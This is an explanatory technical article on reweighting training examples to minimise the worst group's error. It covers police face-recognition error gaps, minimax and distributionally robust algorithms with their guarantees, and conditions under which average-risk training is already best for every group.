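# Reweighting training examples to reduce the worst group's error: when it helps and what it costs

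## The worst-group objective and the sources of group error

Developers usually train a prediction model to minimize its average error over a set of past examples. A group that supplies few of the examples, or whose outcomes are harder to predict, can have a much higher error than everyone else while the average stays low. A common remedy is group reweighting, in which developers count some training examples more heavily than others, most often to reduce error for whichever group has the highest. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate for other groups.

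In an independent test, the face recognition algorithm used by British police returned wrong matches far more often for some groups than for others. Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how evaluators searched for 401 recruited people in a database of about 180,000 images. At a match threshold of 0.8, the algorithm returned the right person in 99.0% of searches for people in the database and a wrong person in 2.7% of searches for people not in it. This wrong-match rate was 0.04% for White subjects and 9.9% for Black women. The figure for Black women rests on only 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 points, but chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference. The rate for Black men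 was 0.4%, so the 5.5% rate for all Black subjects, like the overall rate, understates the problem for Black women.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the wrong matches for every group, but the correct match rate fell to 91.9% overall and to 86.9% for Black subjects. Trained staff check the candidates by eye, and the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm.

Unlike a threshold, which is applied to a finished model, reweighting acts during training. The same pattern appears in the ordinary classifiers that developers apply reweighting to. In *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, a standard image network reached 92.34% accuracy overall on one dataset but 65.91% on its worst subgroup. A newer architecture raised the worst subgroup's accuracy to 74.19% on that dataset but made no difference on another, where the worst subgroup's accuracy stayed near 71%.

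### From the average to the maximum

Let x stand for what the model can see about a case and y for the outcome to predict. A model h turns x into a prediction h(x), and a loss L(h(x), y) measures how wrong the prediction is: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, say, or the squared distance between the two numbers. Training chooses h from a model class H, such as all linear classifiers or all decision trees of depth 4. The capacity of the class is how varied the patterns are that it can represent. Average-risk training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, chooses

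the h in H that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over all n training examples. Now divide the examples into K groups, with n_k examples in group k. The group error e_k(h) is the average loss over the examples of group k, and the worst-group error is the highest of these. Minimax training chooses

the h in H that minimises max_k e_k(h).

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) uses similar notation but also allows h to be a random mixture of models. Several models may share the lowest possible maximum group error and still differ in average error, so the paper's second version of the problem minimises average error while keeping every group's error at or below a chosen number γ. Setting γ slightly above the lowest possible maximum sometimes improves average accuracy considerably.

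When each example belongs to exactly one group, the average error equals Σ_k (n_k/n) e_k(h), so average-risk training already weights the groups by size, as Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) point out in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*. Reweighting replaces the shares n_k/n with other weights λ_k that sum to one, so each example in group k counts for λ_k/n_k. If a group has 5% of the data and its weight rises to one half, each of its examples counts 19 times as much as an example from the rest. The largest value of Σ_k λ_k e_k(h) over all possible weights is max_k e_k(h), because the most unfavourable choice puts all the weight on the worst group. Minimax training is therefore weighted training against the most unfavourable weights, which algorithms find by repeatedly retraining and raising the weight of groups whose error stays high.

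The Pareto front is the set of models for which no group's error can fall without another's rising. Minimising a weighted sum of the groups' errors, with every weight above zero, always gives a model on the front. Conversely, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) showed in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that every model on the front corresponds to some choice of weights, provided that the losses are convex and the model class contains all blends of its members. Reweighting therefore chooses a point on the front but does not move the front, so a group that does badly everywhere along it needs a different model class or better data.

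### Where the objective comes from

In statistics, a minimax rule minimizes the worst-case expected loss across the situations allowed for. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) applies this criterion to estimating fair predictors. The situations there are possible states of the world, only one of which is real. When the situations are groups of people, all of them are real at once, and the reason to focus on the worst becomes moral rather than prudential.

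The moral argument for minimising the worst group's error comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just arrangement makes the worst off as well off as possible. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) expressed this as a training objective that maximises the lowest group utility. Replacing utility with loss gives the minimax formula. They stressed that the principle permits inequality between groups, unlike rules that aim to close the gap.

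Two earlier lines of work trained models for a worst case. In 2018 Hashimoto and colleagues used a version of distributionally robust optimisation to guard against high loss on any sufficiently large set of examples, without group labels. Mohri and colleagues developed agnostic federated learning, which guards against the worst mixture of several data sources. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues applied distributionally robust optimisation to known groups and called the method group DRO. In 2020 Martinez and colleagues treated the problem as one of fairness between groups and also required the chosen model to lie on the Pareto front. Diana and colleagues extended this work to regression and to overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60.

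### Lowest maximum, equal errors, equal weight

People who want a model to "treat groups fairly" may want the lowest maximum error across groups, equal errors, or equal weight for each group in training. The third aim is balancing, which sets every λ_k to 1/K regardless of the errors. In an invented example that shows how these aims differ, group A has 90% of the examples, group B has 10%, and the model class contains four models.

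| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average over all examples | Mean of the two groups | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 30% | 6.6% | 17% | average-risk training |
| 2 | 8% | 22% | 9.4% | 15% | balancing |
| 3 | 14% | 19% | 14.5% | 16.5% | minimax training |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | equal errors |

Each aim leads to a different model. A weight on group B below one third gives model 1, a weight between one third and two thirds gives model 2, and a weight above two thirds gives model 3. No choice of weight gives model 4, because model 3 is better for both groups.

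That last point holds generally. In a model with equal errors, the common error is also the maximum, so it cannot be below the lowest achievable maximum. No group therefore does better under equal errors than under the minimax model, and some may do worse. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most families in such data are disadvantaged, and raising the error for some of them to match the others would help nobody. With only two groups, the minimax model (model 3 here) also has the smallest gap of any model on the Pareto front, which may be why minimizing the worst error is easy to confuse with equalizing errors. With three or more groups, another model on the front can have a smaller gap.

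The same ordering appears in real data. Martinez and colleagues used clinical notes to predict deaths in intensive care. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they survived. The smallest group had 0.4% of the patients.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
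| Balancing | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Balancing lowered average accuracy by about 10 points and raised the worst group's accuracy by 48. Going on to minimax lowered the average by another 3 points and raised the worst group by 6. Equalising afterwards lowered the average by almost 4 more without improving the worst group, and it required knowing each patient's group when making a prediction. The trade-off from balancing looks so favourable partly because the groups are defined in part by survival. Most patients live, so a model that nearly always predicts survival scores well on average but fails those who die.

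### Three ways to draw the groups

The most familiar groups are defined by a personal attribute such as sex, ethnicity or age, or by a combination of these. Such a group is recoverable if its membership can be worked out from the model's inputs. Laws on credit and insurance sometimes forbid using the attribute itself as an input, but other inputs may still reveal it.

A group can also be a class, meaning one of the labels the model can assign. Martinez and colleagues treated seven types of skin lesion as groups, using photographs in which the most common type made up 67% of the images and the rarest about 1%. Worst-group error is then the error on the type the model most often misdiagnoses.

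When the target is a number, such as income, there are no classes, but one can sort the training examples by the target and divide them into quartiles. Quartiles are a convention, and other divisions are possible. *Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing* (2026), for example, describes bins placed according to how well a straight line fits each stretch of the target. Because quartiles are equal in size, balancing them reproduces average-risk training exactly, and only weights that depend on the errors can change the model.

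Classes and quartiles are groups defined by the outcome, so a new case's group is unknown at prediction time, because knowing it would reveal all or part of the answer. A model can also get every case in a class right by always predicting that class, at the expense of every other class. This shortcut doesn't exist for groups defined by personal attributes, such as women or people over 60.

### Why one group's error is higher

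Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

expected error of group k = noise_k + bias_k + variance_k.

Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available inputs would make. Bias is the loss from patterns that the model class cannot represent, measured by comparing the model's typical prediction with the best possible one. Variance is the loss from having too few examples, so that a different sample would have produced a different model. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) uses the same decomposition for image classifiers. The parts add up for squared error, but the formula for error rates needs signs inside the terms because random variation sometimes corrects a prediction that would typically be wrong.

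More informative variables can reduce the noise in a group's error, a more flexible model class can reduce the bias, and more examples can reduce the variance. In census data on income, Chen and colleagues found a higher error rate for men than for women. Using one method, they estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so much of that gap probably comes from limits on how well the inputs can predict income. But the gap in false negatives (high earners classed as low earners) shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, which suggests that variance contributed to it. In data on book ratings, they estimated that more reviews for the less represented sex of author might remove the gap.

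Unequal predictability seems to be common. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) examined 400 combinations of US state, input variable and division by sex or race, again with income as the target. They measured how much the best linear model for each group could improve on guessing the mean. The possible improvement was roughly similar for the two groups in only 27% of the combinations.

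Reweighting cannot reduce noise, because noise does not depend on the model h. In minimax training, the group with the highest error may therefore be one on which the model already does as well as any model could. For this reason, some researchers use excess error, or regret, which is a group's error minus the lowest error any model in the class could reach on it. Whether to focus on the highest error or the highest excess error is partly an ethical question. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalize their errors only by adding bias or variance, unless more information about the cases is available.

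Of the sources of group error, reweighting can affect bias the most. A straight line fitted to a curve can be accurate for the young or for the old but not for both, and the weights determine which. Changing them shifts the misfit from one group to another, but the model is still a straight line. Similarly, when two groups have the same inputs but different typical outcomes, and the model isn't given group membership, it makes the same prediction for both. The weights then determine which group's typical outcome the prediction is closer to.

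When a group's error comes from variance, weighting can make it worse. If 50 of 1,000 examples come from the small group, balancing the groups means counting each of those 50 examples 19 times, which adds no new data. For estimating an average, the weighted sample is worth about 190 equally weighted examples. Diana and colleagues bound how far a group's error on new data can stray from its training error. The bound shrinks roughly inversely with the square root of the group's size, grows with the model's capacity, and does not depend on the weights, so the smallest group determines the guarantee for the worst-group error. The extreme case is an interpolating model, which is flexible enough to fit every training example exactly. Its training error is zero in every group, so the weighted sum is zero whatever the weights, and the objective does not reflect a group's error on new data.

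## Algorithms that find the weights, and what is proved about them

Minimax training is weighted training against the least favourable weights, which are unknown in advance because they depend on the errors of models not yet trained. Diana and colleagues find them by treating training as a repeated game between two players. In each round, a learner picks the best model for the current group weights, and a regulator then raises the weights of the groups with the highest errors.

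### The learner and the regulator

In their algorithm, MinimaxFair, the regulator first sets each group's weight λ_k to the group's share of the data, so the first model is the average-risk one. Each round then has two steps:

1. The learner finds the model h in H that minimises Σ_k λ_k e_k(h).
2. The regulator multiplies each λ_k by exp(η e_k(h)), where η is a step size.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the learner, so one can rescale them to sum to one at any point.

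The four invented models from the previous section show how this works. Group A has 90% of the examples. The example uses a step size of 10, far larger than the theory recommends, so that the weights move quickly. In round 1 the learner picks model 1, which is wrong on 4% of group A and 30% of group B. Group A's weight grows from 0.9 to 0.9 × exp(0.4) = 1.34 and group B's from 0.1 to 0.1 × exp(3) = 2.01, which gives group B 60% of the total.

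| Round | Weight on B | Learner's choice | Error, group A | Error, group B | New weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | model 1 | 4% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | model 2 | 8% | 22% | 86% |
| 3 | 86% | model 3 | 14% | 19% | 91% |

Group B has the higher error under model 3 too, so its weight keeps growing and the learner picks model 3 in every later round.

The algorithm outputs the models from all the rounds and predicts each new case with one of them, drawn at random, so early models affect the expected error. Group B's expected error is 23.7% after three rounds and 19.5% after 30, close to model 3's 19%.

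Here the last model would have done as well as the mixture. Suppose instead that there are two groups of equal size and only two models. Model P is wrong on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and model Q is wrong on 30% of A and 10% of B. Either model alone has a worst-group error of 30%. As the weights swing back and forth, the learner alternates between P and Q, so stopping at any point leaves one or the other. Drawing P or Q with equal probability gives an expected error of 20% in both groups, which neither model can match alone.

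The drawback is that two people with identical records can get different predictions. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues object to this in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2022), at least where predictions strongly affect people. For linear regression, one can easily avoid this by averaging the coefficients of all the models. Squared error is convex, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses, so the resulting single model is at least as good as the mixture for every group. A majority vote also gives identical records the same prediction for classifiers, but with a weaker guarantee. The vote is wrong on a case only if at least half the models are, so its error in a group can be up to twice the mixture's.

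### The guarantee and what it assumes

For K groups and losses between 0 and 1, Diana and colleagues prove that after T = ln K / (2τ²) rounds, the worst-group error of the mixture is within a tolerance τ of the lowest possible. With two groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 3,470 rounds, and each round requires a complete fit of the model. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of rounds, as does going from 2 groups to 16, so the number of groups matters much less than the tolerance.

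The proof combines two facts. Let V be the lowest worst-group error that any mixture can reach.

- The mixture that reaches V has a weighted error of at most V under any weights, since a weighted average cannot exceed the maximum. The learner picks the best model for the current weights, so the learner's weighted error is also at most V in every round.
- Under the exponential update, the average weighted error over T rounds falls short of any single group's average error by at most √(ln K / (2T)). This is a standard result about repeated games.

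The mixture's error on each group equals that group's average error over the rounds, so it is at most V + √(ln K / (2T)). Setting the second term equal to τ gives the number of rounds.

The standard form of the second fact assumes equal starting weights and a step size of √(8 ln K / T), or 0.04 in the example with 3,470 rounds. The paper omits the square root, apparently by mistake, and its algorithm starts with weights equal to the group shares. With that start, the logarithm of one over the smallest group's share replaces ln K. The intensive care data in the previous section had eight groups, the smallest with 0.4% of the patients, so the algorithm would need about 2.7 times as many rounds. This correction is modest, but it is largest for datasets with very small groups.

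The requirement for an exact solver is more serious. If the learner's model does not minimise the weighted error, its weighted error may exceed V, and the first fact fails. For least-squares regression, an exact solution is easy to compute as long as no weight is negative, but squared error with negative weights is no longer convex. Minimax training never needs negative weights, while algorithms that equalise errors sometimes do, because raising a well-served group's error can help make the errors equal.

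In classification, the aim is usually to reduce the 0/1 error, the share of answers that are wrong. This error changes in jumps as the model's parameters change, and there is no efficient general method for minimising it, so developers train with a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the error rate. The most common surrogate is the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The guarantee then applies to the group with the highest log-loss, which may not be the group with the highest error rate. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 in every case in group A. It makes no errors there, but its log-loss is 0.51. In group B, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.05 in the tenth. Its error rate there is 10%, but its average log-loss is only 0.31, so the regulator raises the weight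 of group A.

The regulator can use 0/1 errors while the learner minimises the log-loss. This version has no guarantee, although Abernethy and colleagues found that it generally performed much like the other version. Diana and colleagues call their method a principled heuristic for classification, which seems right.

### Capping the error and tracing the trade-off

A second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, solves the version of the problem with a cap γ on every group's error. The regulator now gives each group k an extra weight λ_k, which starts at zero and is added to the group's share p_k. After each round the regulator adds η(e_k(h) − γ) to each λ_k, without letting it fall below zero, and the learner minimises Σ_k (p_k + λ_k) e_k(h).

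With the four invented models and a cap of 20.5%, group B's extra weight rises whenever the learner picks model 1 or 2 and falls whenever it picks model 3. The weight settles around 1.7, where models 2 and 3 tie, and the output approaches an equal mixture of the two. Changing the cap gives other points on the trade-off curve.

| Cap γ on group error | Best mixture | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | model 1 | 6.6% |
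| 26% | half model 1, half model 2 | 8.0% |
| 22% | model 2 | 9.4% |
| 20.5% | half model 2, half model 3 | 12.0% |
| 19% | model 3 | 14.5% |

Each point taken off the worst group's error raises average error by 0.35 points as the cap is lowered from 30% to 22%, and by 1.7 points as it is lowered from 22% to 19%. The regulator also settled on an extra weight of 1.7 under the 20.5% cap, because at the solution a group's extra weight equals the rate at which average error rises when the cap is tightened slightly. Developers can therefore tell from the weights how much average error a small further improvement would add.

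To trace the curve on real data, Diana and colleagues first run MinimaxFair to find the lowest possible cap. They use the average-risk model's worst-group error as the highest cap, then run the relaxed algorithm for a range of caps between the two. Because the output can be a random mixture, every point on a straight line between two solutions is also achievable.

A cap is also necessary for controlling false positives, such as predicting that someone will reoffend when they do not. A model that never predicts reoffending has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so the exact minimax solution is useless. Capping the rate at 5%, for example, also allows models that sometimes predict reoffending.

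The proof for the relaxed algorithm requires (1/(4τ²)) × (1/τ² + 2K)² rounds. For two groups and a tolerance of ten percentage points, this is about 270,000 rounds, compared with 35 for MinimaxFair. At a tolerance of one point, it is about 250 billion. Diana and colleagues nevertheless obtained smooth curves on real data, so the bound is probably very pessimistic. It guarantees that the method eventually works but is almost no help in deciding how long to run it.

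### Other ways to update the weights

Martinez and colleagues also refit a weighted model in each round, but their algorithm, APStar, uses a cruder update. It records the lowest worst-group error so far and moves the weights towards the groups whose current error is at or above that level. Those groups share the added weight equally, however far above it they are. The moves shrink while the worst-group error does not improve, and APStar outputs the best single model found. In the four-model example, if each move covers half the distance to 100%, group B's weight goes from 10% to 55% to 77.5%, and APStar reaches model 3 on its third fit.

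There is no proof that APStar converges. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that its weights could cycle in pathological cases. It succeeded in all of their simulated problems with three groups, usually in fewer rounds than an exponential update. A single weighted model cannot always reach the minimax error. With models P and Q, APStar would return one of them, with a worst-group error of 30%. Martinez and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model class contains blends of its members, which they argue is roughly true of large neural networks.

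Two practical features partly make up for this. APStar measures group errors on held-out validation data, so the weights can still adjust when training errors are uninformative. And when the groups are classes, developers can train one model to estimate the class probabilities and rescale them for each new set of weights, so each round takes almost no computation. The standard version of APStar trains directly on the examples, so Diana and colleagues' criticism that it relies on knowledge of the underlying distributions applies only to the rescaling shortcut and its equivalent for other kinds of groups.

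Abernethy and colleagues give two methods that avoid refitting. The sampling method finds the group with the highest current loss on a comparison set, draws one example from that group and takes one gradient step, a small change in the model's parameters that reduces the loss on that example. The accelerated method keeps a weight for every group and updates the weights exponentially, as MinimaxFair does. It takes each gradient step on the weighted loss over all the examples, with a correction based on the previous step. Both methods return the average of the parameters over all steps, so the result is one ordinary model.

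| Method | Work per step | Output | Proven gap from the lowest worst-group loss after T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinimaxFair | full weighted fit | random mixture | √(ln K / (2T)) |
| APStar | full weighted fit | best single model | none |
| Sampling | gradient on one example | averaged parameters | WL / √T, on average |
| Accelerated | gradient on all examples | averaged parameters | 2WL √(ln K) / T |

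W is how far the parameters can lie from their starting point, L is how steeply the group losses can change, and all gaps are in training loss. If WL is 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 with two groups takes 10,000 steps of the sampling method or 167 of the accelerated one. On 100,000 examples, those 167 steps require about 17 million gradient calculations, so the accelerated method does not necessarily need less computation. But the sampling method must remeasure every group's loss before each step, which takes little computation only if the comparison set is small.

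These proofs assume that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, instead of assuming an exact solver. Squared error and log-loss are convex for linear models, but 0/1 error is not, so classifiers still need a surrogate loss. Neither method has a guarantee for neural networks, though developers can run the same updates on them. Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO is a stochastic version designed for neural networks.

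To reach intermediate points on the trade-off curve, Abernethy and colleagues draw each example from the whole population with probability p and from the worst group otherwise. This also keeps one very hard group from supplying all the training examples. The method is simpler than the cap but less convenient for setting policy, because people can debate γ as a level of error, whereas p has no direct meaning. In their experiments, their methods reached solutions similar to those of MinimaxFair and APStar, so the choice depends mainly on how much computation each method needs and whether a random output is acceptable.

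### When group labels are missing

All of these methods require a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have. Lahoti and colleagues point out that US lenders, for example, generally may not ask for an applicant's race or sex.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, play the same game but treat every example as its own group, with its own weight. In each round the regulator draws an example, favouring those with high weights, and raises its weight if the model gets it wrong. If some model in the class can fit every example, the game yields a modest number of classifiers whose majority vote makes no mistakes on the training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler describe the method as an online version of AdaBoost, which trains a series of classifiers and gives more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Their reason for using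 it is that a model with an average error of 1% could be wrong on every case of a type that makes up 0.5% of the data. But a single mislabelled example can make the solution meaningless, so they also propose versions that tolerate outliers.

A compromise is to protect every sufficiently large set of examples. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) need the developer to specify only α, the smallest share of the data that any group might have. They minimise the highest average loss under any reweighting within a set distance of equal weights. If the weights average 1, this distance is the average squared difference between an example's weight and 1, and it can be at most (1/α − 1)². The highest average loss is then an upper bound on the average loss of every group with a share of at least α, whoever its members are.

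The method ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.3 has no influence, and one with a loss of 1.5 gets five times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7.

Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that retrain on their users' data, where people who get poor predictions leave and their group shrinks in the next training set. In their simulation of two groups that started out equal in size, one group usually lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining to minimize average risk, while the robust method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

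But the bound can be far above the true worst-group loss. Putting all the weight on a group with 10% of the data requires a distance of 9, because its members' weights rise to 10 and everyone else's fall to 0. The formula allows a distance of 81, which is enough to put all the weight on the 1.2% of examples with the highest loss. Those may be outliers, or a few very hard examples from a group whose average loss is low. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the "groups" it protects may differ from those that have suffered discrimination.

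*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) identifies a further difficulty for classification. Under 0/1 error all wrong answers have the same loss, so the most unfavourable weights move as much weight as possible from right answers to wrong ones. The resulting robust error depends on how many answers are wrong, regardless of which groups they come from. Hu and colleagues prove that it ranks models in the same order as average error does, until the robust error reaches 100% and cannot separate them.

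The four invented models make the effect plain. Here the weights may move a distance of 9, just enough to cover group B.

| Model | Average error | Worst case, a weight for each example | Worst case, a weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 81% | 30% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 97% | 22% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 100% | 19% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

When each example can be weighted independently, the robust objective selects model 1, which is the average-risk model and the worst one for group B. When all members of a group must share a weight, it selects model 3.

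Surrogate losses only partly avoid the problem. Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a model class that contains every possible classifier, robust training with common surrogates can return the same classifier as average-risk training. For smaller classes, they prove only that a solution of the robust problem also solves an average-risk problem with a steeper loss, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. A steeper loss can still move the boundary of a linear classifier, and in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation the boundary moved in the smaller group's favour. But the theory doesn't guarantee this, and the steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers. The problem is less serious for regression, where developers often train and evaluate with the same loss, so robustness in training carries over to the measure they care about.

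The proofs depend on being able to weight each example separately. Hu and colleagues prevent this by tying the weights to known groups, which means group labels are needed again. Lahoti and colleagues restrict the weights by having a second model, the adversary, set each one from the example's inputs and correct outcome. The two models train in turn, the main model to reduce the weighted loss and the adversary to increase it. Each weight is 1 plus the ratio of the adversary's output for that example to its average output over the data, so no example drops out. A simple adversary can raise the weight of a whole region, such as positive cases with low values of some input, but it cannot single out mislabelled examples scattered at random.

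The capacity of the adversary therefore matters as much as that of the main model. A flexible adversary can pick out individual examples, which brings back the sensitivity to outliers. On small datasets, Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear one. They support the method with experiments but don't prove that it converges, and they report that it does worse when the outcome labels are noisy. The adversary can also give a group more weight only if its members differ from everyone else in their inputs or outcomes.

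## Proofs on why limited capacity gives weights something to do

Searching for the best weights is worthwhile only if changing them changes the model's errors, and often it doesn't. If the model class contains one model that is best for every group, training with any positive weights finds it or an equally good one. Weights matter when no model in the class is best for every group, so that training has to trade one group's error against another's. A small regression example shows how this trade-off arises.

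### One slope for two groups

Suppose a developer predicts y from a single input x, which has mean 0 and mean square 1 in both groups. For group A, which is 90% of people, y = x. For group B, the other 10%, y = 0. The model is

prediction = t·x,

so training chooses only the slope t. Group A's mean squared error is (1 − t)² and group B's is t². With weight λ on group A and 1 − λ on group B, training minimises λ(1 − t)² + (1 − λ)t², and the solution is t = λ.

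| Weight on group B | Slope t | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (average-risk) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 50% (minimax) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Minimax training lowers the worst-group error by 0.56 and raises the average by 0.16. Early increases in group B's weight raise the average much less than later ones. Going from 10% to 20% lowers group B's error by 0.17 and raises the average by 0.01, while going from 40% to 50% lowers group B's error by 0.11 and raises the average by 0.07. The average error equals 0.09 + (t − 0.9)², which is flat near its lowest point, while group B's error is already falling steeply there. Smooth losses generally behave this way, so where weights matter at all, a little extra weight on the worst group barely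 raises the average error.

Adding group membership to the model as a separate term does not reduce group B's error. Let b be 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, and let the model be t·x + c·b. Since x averages zero in group B, any nonzero c adds c² to that group's error and leaves group A's unchanged. Training therefore sets c to zero, and every number in the table stays the same. The new term can only shift the level of the predictions, but the groups differ in slope. Adding a term in b·x lets the slope differ by group. Training then gives a slope of 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and both errors are zero under any positive weights.

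More flexibility doesn't help by itself either. Suppose the model can be any function f of x but doesn't receive b. If x has the same distribution in both groups, the weighted loss at each value of x is λ(x − f)² + (1 − λ)f². This is lowest at f = λx, which is a straight line, so a linear model already does as well as any function of x can.

| Worst-group error (average-risk / minimax) | Linear model | Any function of the inputs |
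|---|---|---|
| Input x only | 0.81 / 0.25 | 0.81 / 0.25 |
| Inputs x and group membership | 0.81 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 |

*To Split or Not to Split* (2020) analyses the gain from training a separate classifier for each group within the same model class. The gain is small when the groups have similar best classifiers, and largest when they have similar inputs but different best classifiers, as in the two-slope example. In one case with single-threshold classifiers, any shared classifier has a loss of at least 1/2 on the disadvantaged group, and splitting lowers that group's loss by 1/2. However, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly interpreted as ruling out different models for different groups of borrowers, according to *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. A lender may therefore have to accept a compromise that a richer model would avoid.

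Developers can sometimes find the minimax compromise without group labels. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) considers data from hidden groups that each follow a different linear model. Training minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss. As that fraction shrinks, the solution moves from the ordinary least-squares fit to the fit with the lowest worst-group error. The examples are stylised, and the difficulties with outliers and classification from the previous section still apply.

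### When average-risk training is already best for every group

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, proved that two conditions together make weights unnecessary:

- **Recoverability:** for each group k, the model class contains a function A_k(x) that equals 1 for every training example in the group and 0 for every other example.
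- **Joining:** if f, g and h are in the class, so is h(x)f(x) + (1 − h(x))g(x). With A_k in place of h, this means that the class can use one model for group k and another for everyone else.

Under both conditions, a model with the lowest average training loss also has the lowest training loss that the class can reach on each group separately. The proof is short:

1. Let f be an average-risk model, and suppose that some other model f_k has a lower loss on group k.
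2. Join the two, using f_k for members of group k and f for everyone else. The conditions guarantee that the joined model is in the class.
3. The joined model has a lower loss on group k and the same loss on everyone else, so its average loss is below f's. But f already had the lowest average loss, so f_k cannot exist.

No model in the class does better on any group, so none has a lower worst-group error. Every group's excess error is zero, and the Pareto front is a single point. The same argument works for any positive weights, because the joined model changes the loss of only one group. An average-risk model may even be better than a given minimax model, which minimizes the worst group's error but can have unnecessarily high error on the other groups. The groups' errors can still differ, since one group may have noisier outcomes.

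Both conditions are necessary in the two-slope example. The linear model with the term c·b satisfies recoverability because b is a linear function of the inputs, but it fails joining because b·x is not linear in them. The flexible model that receives only x fails recoverability.

In general, though, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Singh and colleagues also proved that any model that is best for every group at once minimises the average loss. Average-risk training therefore finds such a model whenever the class contains one. If y = x held for both groups, a single slope would fit both without using group membership.

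When both conditions hold and training uses squared error or log-loss, the average-risk model is also calibrated within each group of the training data. Among the members of a group given a 30% probability, for example, 30% have the outcome. Developers can then choose thresholds for each group to meet other fairness rules, if the law allows it.

Decision trees of unlimited depth satisfy the joining condition, and so do random forests and boosted trees built from them. Trees of limited depth don't, because joining two trees of depth 4 means putting a split on group membership above them, which makes a tree of depth 5. Singh and colleagues also include neural networks, because a large enough network can approximate almost any function. But the networks of a fixed size may not include the joined model, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check the condition for a given class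 of models.

When the loss is non-convex, a minimax model can sit at a local maximum of the weighted loss, so minimising that loss leads away from it, towards a model that favours one group. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) treats this as a sign that the two goals are incompatible or that the model lacks the capacity to achieve both. Adding parameters to the network will probably remove such points.

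When groups overlap, Singh and colleagues suggest treating every combination of attributes as its own group. A model that is best for each combination is also best for a broader group such as women, because the error for women is an average over the combinations that include them. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so five attributes give 32.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) instead defines the goal directly for overlapping groups that depend on the inputs. A single predictor should do nearly as well on every group as the best model in the class for that group. The predictor doesn't have to belong to the class, so joining is no longer a requirement on the class. The main measure of the shortfall averages over the whole population, which favours large groups. A shortfall of 0.01 on this measure allows an excess error of up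 to 0.2 within a group that makes up 5% of the population.

### Partly recoverable groups and new data

Inputs often identify some members of a group but not others. Suppose the class contains a function that picks out at least a share k of a group's training examples and no examples from outside the group. Singh and colleagues proved that an average-risk model then does as well on the identified examples as the group's own best model. Their proof also uses the joining condition, although the theorem statement omits it.

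The theorem gives no guarantee for group members who remain unidentified, and their error can rise. In the two-slope example, suppose an extra input flags 60% of group B and nobody in group A. A model that can change its slope for flagged people predicts them perfectly. Only 4% of the unflagged people belong to group B, so average-risk training gives all unflagged people a slope of 0.96. Group B's overall error falls from 0.81 to 0.37, but the error for its unflagged members rises from 0.81 to 0.92 because the flagged members no longer pull the slope towards zero. Weights still affect the slope for unflagged people. Minimax training sets it to 0.61, which brings both groups' errors to 0.15 but raises the average error from 0.04 to 0.15.

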